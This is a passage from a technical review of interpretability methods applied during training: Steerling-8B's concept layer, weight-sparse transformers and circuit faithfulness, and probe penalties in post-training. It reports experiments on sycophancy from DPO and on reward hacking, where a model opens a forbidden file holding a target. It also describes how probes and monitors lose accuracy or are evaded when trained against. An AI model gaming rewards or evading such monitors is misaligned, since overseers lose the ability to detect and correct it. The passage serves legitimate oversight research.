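When they added the layer, the exponent $\alpha$ went from −0.060 to −0.070 in next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. They describe the effect as a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

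The exponents are more negative for models with the layer because the concept list takes up so much of the smallest models that they perform unusually badly, which makes the later improvement look steep. The researchers therefore don't take the exponents to mean that models with the layer improve faster. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account from the same company, found nearly parallel curves, with slightly higher loss for models with the layer. Both analyses are evidence against a growing penalty in the range they cover. The fits to small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. To measure the layer's effect on loss directly at that size, the company would have to train the same model without it.

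The Steerling-8B base model averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, about a tenth lower than the 57.8 per cent average of six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. It beat LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but was far below OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3 per cent. The gap was wider after instruction tuning. On a different set of tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent and five comparable models averaged 45.4 per cent. All the comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025.

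It's hard to tell how much of this gap comes from the concept layer, because some of it comes from less training compute and two mistakes unrelated to concepts. The pretraining schedule eventually hid most of the tokens in each passage, after which MMLU scores fell by about a quarter from their peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training partly corrected both problems, and raised accuracy on MMLU by 17 points and on school maths problems from 14 to 44 per cent.

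### Whether larger models are easier to read

Madsen and colleagues conclude that models with the layer become easier to understand as they grow. They base this on four metrics:

- Concept loss is the value of $L_{\text{concept}}$ on new text.
- Independence loss is the value of $L_{\text{indep}}$ on new text.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, named or unnamed, instead of the remainder.
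- Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's direction favours match its name.

All four measures improved with compute in both next-token and diffusion models. Increasing model size mainly improved the two losses, while training on more text mainly improved alignment. The table compares predictions from the small diffusion models with the values for Steerling-8B after each stage of training.

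| Metric | Predicted | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The predictions were fairly close, but the trend within a single model was less regular. Independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, and instruction tuning raised it above its value at the end of pretraining.

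Guide Labs chose these metrics, and some of them are less informative than they sound. Concept loss is an average over 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If about eight labels apply to a chunk, as in the classifier's held-out test, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.0023, only slightly worse than the reported 0.002.

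Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts. But the concepts are rare, so even if the model ranks the concepts within a chunk equally well, about 1,280 absent concepts would on average score higher than each one that is present. In the earlier analysis by Ismail and colleagues, the AUROC for detection stayed flat as models grew.

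Concept contribution has a different weakness. It adds up the sizes of the three parts regardless of sign:

$$\frac{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|}{|\hat k\cdot W_y|+|\hat u\cdot W_y|+|\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}.$$

If the named part contributes +5, the unnamed part −5 and the remainder +1, this measure gives concepts a 91 per cent share of the prediction, although the named and unnamed parts cancel out and the whole score comes from the remainder. It also counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could score 0.876 while making most of its predictions through unnamed concepts. Reporting the named share separately would show how much of each prediction an overseer can read without further work.

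Gao and colleagues write that there are no widely accepted metrics for this kind of interpretability, and that common substitutes such as sparsity and disentanglement don't reliably indicate whether people can understand a model.

### Concepts missing from the list

Atlas finds its concepts in the training text, so it inherits some of the bias it could help correct. Its clusters contain about 175 distinct phrases on average, so a concept that the sampled text seldom mentions, such as an AI agent altering its own logs, is unlikely to generate enough phrases for its own cluster and may be merged into a broader one. Developers can add concepts by hand, as they did with the eight alignment labels, but eight out of 33,732 is only a small start toward what overseers need. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the list of concepts before training and that it mostly describes subject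 matter. They expect later versions to include more concepts and let people define their own.

Adding a name works only if the classifier can recognize the concept. Because the classifier has only the text as input, it can't mark a paid review that reads like a sincere one, or a writer's false belief if the classifier makes the same mistake. Missed labels also distort training, because the concept loss counts every unlabeled concept as absent. If the classifier misses a veiled threat, training pushes down the model's value for threats on that passage. For concepts that the classifier recognizes well, an overseer could run it on the model's output instead, but the layer also shows how much each concept contributed to each word.

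Everything without a name goes into the unnamed concepts or the remainder. The independence loss doesn't prevent this, since it only discourages the unnamed part from repeating named information. Guide Labs answers that people can examine the unnamed concepts too. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes finding thousands of new ones, including British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" across six languages. These examples are easy to see in the text, so they are weak evidence that the same search would find something like deception. Naming concepts after training is also the approach the company set out to replace, though here the directions are at least part of the model's own computation.

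The remainder is harder to examine. Forcing it to zero would send every prediction through concepts, but when the researchers tried this in a smaller model, capability fell enough that they kept the remainder. According to the release announcement, removing it from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The results might differ because the tests used models of different sizes and only one had the remainder available during training.

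An outside forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises a broader doubt. Its author had read the announcement but not tested the model, and suspected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Removing a concept's term from the layer changes the output scores by exactly that term's amount, which answers part of the doubt. But the layer comes after nearly all of the transformer's computation. If an agent's earlier layers have already determined that it will delete a log, the concepts contributing to the next word of the command might be "file management" and "shell scripting", which are accurate but don't reveal why the agent is deleting the log. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantee covers particular questions about the output and doesn't make the whole network understandable.

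Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using the layer to find the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppress them. In one example, a prompt leads the model to write instructions for explosive devices. This is a more practical test than the four metrics, but making explosives has a recognizable vocabulary, and Atlas is best at labeling subjects like that. Madsen and colleagues also suggest basing rewards on concepts in post-training. During pretraining, a model gains nothing by hiding a concept, because the concept loss rewards it for matching the labels, whatever they are. Rewards that penalize particular concepts would give the model an incentive to hide them, as penalties based on probes do.

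## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

Labels can teach a model only the concepts a developer has listed, and Steerling-8B's concept layer comes after nearly all the computation an overseer might want to explain. A *regularizer*, a constraint that favours some internal structures over others, leaves the choice of concepts to training but can make the computation easier to follow.

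In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron connects to every dimension of the activations it reads and writes. Training can therefore spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained with most weights set to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages both.

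### Softmax linear units

Researchers at Anthropic had already tried to shape neurons through the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that each layer applies to its neurons with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x).$$

When a concept activates one neuron at 4 and leaves three others at 0, the active neuron keeps a value of about 3.8, but when it activates all four at 1, each value shrinks to 0.25. This difference creates pressure during training to give a concept its own neuron. In blinded tests, people quickly found a clear explanation for 60 per cent of the neurons, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

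With the new function alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. An extra normalization step, which rescales each list of activations to a standard size, removed this disadvantage. But rescaling also restores activations that the function has shrunk, so a model can still use concepts spread over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that the design made some concepts clearer while hiding others, but they thought it was worth using because people could understand more neurons overall.

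### Keeping only the largest weights

A limit on the number of nonzero weights is harder to get around. After every optimizer step, Gao and colleagues keep a fixed share of each matrix's weights, the largest in absolute value, and set the others to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and an update changes them from 0.50, −0.30, 0 and 0 to 0.48, −0.24, 0.01 and −0.25. Training keeps 0.48 and −0.25 and sets the other two to zero. A weight at zero can therefore become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes it larger in absolute value than one of the weights kept in the previous step.

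Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the permitted share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. In most places in the network, the researchers also allow only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. They trained the models on Python code, much of it deliberately simple.

### Finding and reading a circuit

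A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they give each node (a neuron or another single activation in the network) a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0. A node that is switched off keeps its average value $\bar x_i$ whatever the input:

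$$\tilde x_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i .$$

They then leave the model's weights alone and train only the switches, to minimize

$$L_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i ,$$

where $c$ sets the price of keeping a node. A switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The result is the smallest circuit the search can find with a task loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right token a probability of 86 per cent. The size of the circuit is its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

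The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to decide which earlier token to read, and copies the second neuron's signal from that token to the current position. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

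As an example with invented numbers, suppose the string is 20 tokens long and the head gives the opening mark a score of 8 and every other token 0. After the softmax, the head puts about 99 per cent of its attention on the opening mark, so it copies a value of almost exactly +1 or −1.

Four components perform most of this computation. The circuit uses 9 of their 41 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers therefore hope people could eventually trace such circuits without having a task in mind.

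Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and the complete model did make the predicted mistake on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers used their explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen, which is stronger evidence for it than a plausible diagram. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly understandable. Each of the three took about a day of a researcher's time.

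### Sixteen times smaller, at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. But counting edges favours sparse models, because their nodes have fewer connections by design. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from trained image models. The circuits then had about a third or a ninth as many weights but slightly more nodes, so the models' decisions had not become simpler. Training with sparse weights from the start may work better than removing weights afterwards, and a replication that counted nodes partly supports this.

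Gao and colleagues measure capability by pretraining loss and interpretability by circuit size. When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same lowers the loss and makes the circuits smaller. For example, 40,000 nonzero weights give each neuron 40 connections on average in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, and 10 in a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix. The wider model also has more possible positions for each nonzero weight. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

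This method reduces capability much more than any discussed so far. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect sparse models to match dense ones in efficiency or to reach the capability of the best models. They had also been unable to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

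Limiting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. To keep the loss constant when the number of active neurons fell from 64 to 8, layers had to be only about 2.3 times wider. But the models had five layers, and limiting activations doesn't reduce the number of connections that someone tracing a circuit has to follow.

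### Bridges to an existing model

Since sparse models will probably never be the most capable, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain a dense model that already exists. They train the sparse model together with a series of *bridges*, one before each attention or neuron layer. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which converts them back. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder then keeps only the largest values. Besides the usual loss, training minimizes

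$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),h_i^{s}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),h_i^{d}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d}\,\|\,y_i^{d\to s}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(y^{d}\,\|\,y_i^{s\to d}\big).$$

$h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse models' activations at layer $i$, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the activations' size. The dense model's own prediction is $y^d$. The prediction $y_i^{d\to s}$ comes from running the dense model up to layer $i$, converting its activations, and running the rest of the sparse model on them. For $y_i^{s\to d}$, the models swap roles. The last two terms require the converted activations to work in the other model as well as to resemble that model's own activations.

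In one test, the researchers found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect. These are two examples in four-layer models, and the method still requires training a sparse model.

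Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid most of that training. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ of a finished model by the product of two sparse matrices,

$$W\approx AB,$$

and treat each column of $A$, with the matching row of $B$, as a unit that reads from a few activations and writes to a few others. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small and then briefly trained the remaining nonzero values. The loss was 3.44 nats, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The replacement took 21 million tokens of text and the sparse training took 2.9 billion. Yan and colleagues also replaced a single matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters, which doesn't show that replacing all of them would work.

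### Circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

Drori then checked whether the circuits reflected what the complete models were doing. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name, but if the two people always have opposite genders, choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works just as well. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with opposite-gender names. The complete model also chose correctly 81 per cent of the time when both names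 had the same gender, so it must usually have relied on the first name. But many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that used only the second name and almost always failed on same-gender sentences. An overseer who trusted one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted that the complete model would fail on those sentences too.

The search even found a circuit for predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, a task the model had no reason to perform. This circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit than in the complete model. Normalization was partly responsible, as it had been with softmax linear units. Switching off most nodes shrinks the activations, and the final normalization step then magnifies what is left. When Drori prevented this, the circuits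 became much larger.

Drori points out that these results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori also set unused nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues verified that removing their circuits badly damages performance on the tasks, but they acknowledge that the circuits don't pass the strictest test, in which each unused node is given values it takes on other, randomly chosen inputs.

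### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without searching for circuits. They set a single weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule that picks out those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

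They test each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, that undoes 90 per cent of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, that undoes 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of the first figure and 100 per cent minus the second, both of which are 90 per cent here. A weight counts as interpretable if its rule reliably scores at least 75 per cent on new text and applies to no more than half of that text.

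About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' model and 10 per cent in Drori's sparse model. The shares were 1.5 per cent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Drori's pair gives the fairest comparison because both models trained on the same stories. (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe this work as joining a sparse core to a dense output head. Drori's post mentions no such head, and describes sparse models that trained alongside a dense one and were connected to it by bridges.)

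The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they can refer only to nearby tokens. They can't express whether a phrase refers to a person, let alone whether a statement is deceptive. The true share of understandable weights may therefore be higher, but those found so far have little to do with the concepts overseers most need.

### Which concepts a tighter budget keeps

A limit on nonzero weights applies regardless of what a concept means. Training keeps the connections that help prediction enough for their weights to stay large, so it still favors concepts according to their predictive value. If distinguishing what is true from what people would say doesn't improve a model's predictions, making the model sparse adds no training pressure to learn the distinction.

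When a model does compute such a distinction, sparse weights could help an overseer see where the model uses it. In the vault example, a faithful circuit, unlike a probe, might show whether an answer depends on the diamond's position or on how the video looks, which would distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Nobody has traced anything so complex in a sparse model, and Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be very large.

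A tighter limit on nonzero weights might also keep a model from representing rare concepts. This is an inference from how the methods work, since no one appears to have tested it in weight-sparse training. In the toy networks, scarcer capacity raised the value a feature needed to be stored, and a limit on connections could do the same. The reset after every step may make this worse. A connection that helps only with a rare concept gets a large update in few batches, and smaller updates can't add up if training keeps returning the weight to zero. Korznikov and colleagues' training method disfavors rare concepts more explicitly. To avoid wasting neurons, it reinitializes any neuron active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million, so a neuron devoted to something that appears once in 300,000 tokens would not last.

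Yan and colleagues' method also favours common activations. A sparse product can't reproduce a matrix equally well for every input, so they fit it most closely to the activations that occur most often in sample text. An alternative version treats all directions equally and stays closer to the original weights, but it predicts ordinary text less well at high sparsity.

The closest experimental evidence suggests the opposite. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed up to 60 per cent of the weights from already trained language models and compared sparse autoencoders trained before and after the removal. In Llama 3.2 1B with 30 per cent of its weights removed, 96 per cent of the rarest fifth of directions had a close match afterwards, compared with 57 per cent of the most common fifth. The paper suggests that common features are easier to disturb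 because they depend on weights that many features share.

That experiment's result may not hold for models with 99 per cent or more of their weights at zero for much of training. Its autoencoders were also trained on only 1.5 million tokens. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would occur about 15 times in that data, so the autoencoders probably missed the concepts in question here. Zhang cites earlier findings that pruning image models harms some classes and unusual examples far more than others, which gives some reason for concern. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same tokens, but a correlation over all tokens is weak evidence about the rarest ones. A direct test would train sparse and dense models to the same loss and compare how well probes detect rare concepts in each.

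Even if sparse models pass that test, they may represent fewer rare concepts for the same money. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a dense model's size, so a developer who spends a fixed budget on a sparse model gets the capability of a dense model 10 to 30 times smaller than the one that budget could have trained. By Wu and Wei's formula for Qwen2.5, probes for truth judgement would have about 1.7 to 2.1 times the error on a model that much smaller, though nobody knows whether the formula holds for sparse models.

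Gao and colleagues suggest using less compute by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. Distinctions that are rare in ordinary text would then help with many of the predictions, so the choice of data would favour the overseer's concepts, which the limit on weights does not do. They have not reported results for this.

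## Putting probes and readability into the post-training loss

When developers post-train a text predictor into an assistant, they can include a probe's output in the loss instead of using the probe only to check the finished model. Concept labels in pretraining, as in Steerling-8B, reward a model for encoding a concept, whereas probe penalties usually start from a concept the model already encodes and are meant to change what the model does with it. Whether an overseer can still read the concept from the activations afterwards depends on exactly what the loss penalizes.

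### Expressing a concept and relying on it

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire distinguish an overseer's requests about what a model *expresses* from requests about what it *relies* on. A model expresses a concept if the concept appears in its outputs or activations, and an overseer may ask it not to express harmful instructions, for example. A model relies on a concept if changing the concept would change its answer.

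A program that screens résumés should not rely on the applicant's gender. It may still encode gender, which names and pronouns reveal, and it breaks the rule only if the same résumé from someone of another gender would get a different score. Someone who sees only the résumé and the score can't check this, because the dependence is inside the program. Deleting gender from the activations would also satisfy the rule, but the rule doesn't require it. A probe can still read gender if the program encodes it without using it.

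The two requests can also conflict. A model that should refuse harmful requests must keep harmful content out of its replies, but a penalty that removed harmfulness from its activations would also remove the representation its refusals depend on.

### A penalty on reliance

Fel and colleagues turn the request about reliance into a term in the loss. Let $z$ be the activations at some layer and $s(z)$ the score that the rest of the network computes from them. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 along which the activations change when the concept changes. An *attribution* $\nu(z,v)$ measures how much the concept affects the score, and training minimizes

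$$L = R + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big], \qquad \text{for example with } \nu(z,v)=\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary task loss. This attribution is the slope of the score along $v$.

Suppose the résumé screener has one activation for experience and one for gender, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and computes its score as 2 times experience plus 0.5 times gender. Two applicants of different genders who both have an experience value of 1.2 then score 2.9 and 1.9. The slope along the gender direction is 0.5, so the penalty is $0.25\lambda$. If training moves the gender weight to zero, both applicants score 2.4 and the penalty is zero. The gender activation is still $+1$ or $-1$, and a probe can read it as accurately as before.

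Some versions multiply the slope by the activation along $v$. This product is also zero when the model stops encoding the concept, so such a penalty may make the overseer's probe useless. In a test on photographs of birds, every land bird in the training set appeared against land and every water bird against water, so a model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. On the worst combination of bird and background, ordinary training got 51.6 per cent right, while an image model trained with the penalties reached between 93 and 97.7 per cent. The original background probe still had an AUROC near 1 after training with the plain slope penalty, but the most accurate versions brought it close to chance.

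The choice of direction to penalize also matters. Fel and colleagues computed a background direction from 64 birds, each shown against both backgrounds, by subtracting the average activations for one background from those for the other. When they kept the image model fixed and trained only the classifier on top, penalizing this direction gave about 90 per cent accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with about 80 per cent for the direction of a fitted probe. A probe is fitted to separate the examples, and the direction that separates them best may not be the one along which the concept varies.

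Developers may not have labels for the unwanted concept. In a test on chest X-rays, every training image of a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, and no other training image did. A language model picked out the directions of a sparse autoencoder that seemed to respond to something other than the disease. Penalizing these directions worked as well as or better than training on balanced images in several cases, although the researchers still used drain labels to assemble the images and choose the settings.

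### Sycophancy that no single example shows

OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during DPO, the training on preferred and rejected replies. Researchers measure this by having a user reject the model's answer to a factual question and counting how often the model gives in. Yet a language model classified fewer than 1 per cent of the training replies as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than preferred.

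The likely cause is how the developers built the pairs. Most preferred replies come from Qwen3-32B and most rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and DPO pushes the trained model toward the larger one's traits, including those too faint to notice in any one pair. Filtering can do little about this. When Fel and colleagues removed 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe, sycophancy fell only slightly.

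They then penalized reliance on the sycophancy direction. The score $s$ was the margin by which the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one. With the right $\lambda$, the 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all the gains from DPO, as measured by the training loss and six benchmarks, and became no more sycophantic than before. Data filtering, penalties on individual replies and special prompts reduced sycophancy only about as much as they reduced learning in general, as a lower learning rate also does. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

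The original direction still detected sycophancy afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.931 compared with 0.981, and a newly fitted linear probe detected it perfectly throughout training. But only the version of the penalty that multiplies slope by activation did this well. Several others that had worked on the bird photographs failed here, so a developer can't assume a penalty that works on one task will work on another.

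### Reward hacking and the path of the gradient

For reward hacking, Fel and colleagues penalized expression. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the instructions give only a range that contains the target. The target is in a second file, which the instructions forbid the model to open. A correct solution on attempt $n$ earns a reward of $0.8 + 0.2/n$, so knowing the target from the start helps the model earn more. The model can also get the full reward without opening the file, by learning that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

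Ordinary training raised the share of runs that opened the file from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The researchers then subtracted a probe's score from the reward. The probe recognizes forbidden actions, and each run's score is the highest value it reaches, relative to 31 other runs in the same group. They computed the score in three ways:

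- from the model in training, as a number that affects only the reward;
- from the same model, with gradients also passing through the score, so that each update directly changes the activations the probe reads;
- from a separate, frozen model that reads the finished run.

All three nearly eliminated the forbidden action and raised honest solutions to between 96 and 98 per cent. Removing the offending runs from the training data worked in only one of three attempts. The penalties also worked on chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, which the models had never trained on. The starting model opened that file in 30 per cent of runs, and the penalized models opened it in at most 0.4 per cent.

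When gradients passed through the score, the original probe's accuracy (averaged over forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 98 to 57 per cent after 150 updates. In the other two cases, it stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. A newly fitted linear probe reached 97 or 98 per cent in all three.

The puzzle is a mild test because it has only one forbidden shortcut. When Ward and colleagues penalized one trick that their monitor recognized, the model took up another that the monitor missed. An experiment with a single shortcut can't show whether adding a probe score to the loss would have the same effect.

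### Training against probes for harm and dishonesty

Two months earlier, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen had made probes the only source of a model's safety training. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, have the model write replies to harmful and harmless prompts, score every token of the replies with one or more probes, and update the model to lower the scores. With $K$ probes and a set $\mathcal T$ of tokens, the loss is

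$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\,1+z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big),$$

where $z_k(h_t)$ is the score that probe $k$ gives to the activations $h_t$.

A score above 0 means that the probe classifies the token as harmful. The left-hand term, a *hinge loss*, is zero only when the score is $-1$ or lower, which leaves a margin below the threshold of 0. For a single probe, scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −1.3 give losses of 1.5, 0.6 and 0. The KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour by penalizing changes in its predictions on answers to ordinary requests.

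For the harm experiments, the researchers started from two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusals. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. For the dishonesty experiments, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed detector can therefore stop being informative when it is used in training. Refitting the probes after every model update reduced harmfulness much further. In a later run of this method by Fel and colleagues, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.16 in Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 in Llama.

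Libon and colleagues define utility as the average score on tests of general knowledge, school maths and instruction following, relative to the starting model. From each run they picked the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness, or the highest honesty, among those that kept at least 95 per cent of the starting model's utility. The honesty test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere. Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 before training, 0.63 after training against one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes, with no loss of utility. The test has only 100 prompts, and the researchers used its results to choose checkpoints, so the gains may look slightly larger than they are.

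The honest replies were coherent and often challenged a false premise in the question. At most 1 per cent of the replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe loss penalizes harmful activations but doesn't specify what a good answer is, and none of the three utility tests would detect this kind of damage.

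Libon and colleagues then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and compared them with probes on the originals. Both read the concepts about equally well:

| AUROC of a newly fitted probe | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Dishonesty, Qwen3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

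These figures come from ready-made examples of the same type that the probes trained on. They show that the models still distinguish harmful from harmless text, but not that a probe would catch harm in an unfamiliar form.

### Two ways to freeze a detector

Fel and colleagues repeated the harm experiment with the same training data and the same anchor, but used the score as a reward. They ran each reply through a frozen copy of the starting model and gave each token a score $z_t$ based on the position of its activations along a harmfulness direction. Because a harmless word can begin a harmful passage, they assigned each token the discounted sum of its own score and those of later tokens, $G_t=\sum_k\gamma^k z_{t+k}$, with $\gamma$ below 1. The table compares this method with the refitted probes, again at checkpoints that kept 95 per cent of utility.

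| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Same, on new requests | Utility | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral, before | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, refitted probes | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama, before | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama, refitted probes | 0.19 | 90% | 86% | 0.96 | 0.52 |
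| Llama, frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% | 1.04 | 0.85 |

Unlike refitted probes, the frozen copy nearly eliminated harmful replies at matched utility, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Mistral refused a third of the harmless requests that were not used to choose the checkpoint. The utility score doesn't count these refusals.

Fixed probes failed in Zurich and Tübingen while a frozen reader did best at Goodfire, but the studies froze different things. Libon and colleagues fixed the probe while the model it read kept changing, and gradients passed through the score. Fel and colleagues froze the entire model that does the reading, so a given text always gets the same score. They also tried reading the model in training and refitting the direction after every update. As long as the score served only as a reward, harmfulness was again about 0.01. How the score enters training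 therefore seems to matter more than whether the detector is fixed.

This conclusion is based on one run per setting. The main comparison also uses a single refitted probe, although Libon and colleagues had reached lower harmfulness with their set of 16 probes.

The other disagreement is about what it means to keep a concept monitorable. Libon and colleagues count a concept as monitorable if a new probe can read it. Fel and colleagues confirm that a new probe can, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, but they find that the original probe fails and trace the failure to the gradient. When they added a direct penalty through the original probe to a method that had left it working, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. After 400 updates with the refitted method, its AUROC was 0.30 in Mistral, which means the probe mostly ranked harmful replies below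 safe ones.

This does little harm to an overseer who refits the probe for every new version of a model. But refitting takes labelled examples, and according to Wu and Wei's measurements, a difficult concept in a 7-billion-parameter model may require tens of thousands of them. An overseer who keeps using the old probe can't tell from its scores that it has failed. The frozen copy is also unsafe to train against indefinitely. After long training, the models answered with moralizing lectures or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless.

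### Whether monitors belong in training at all

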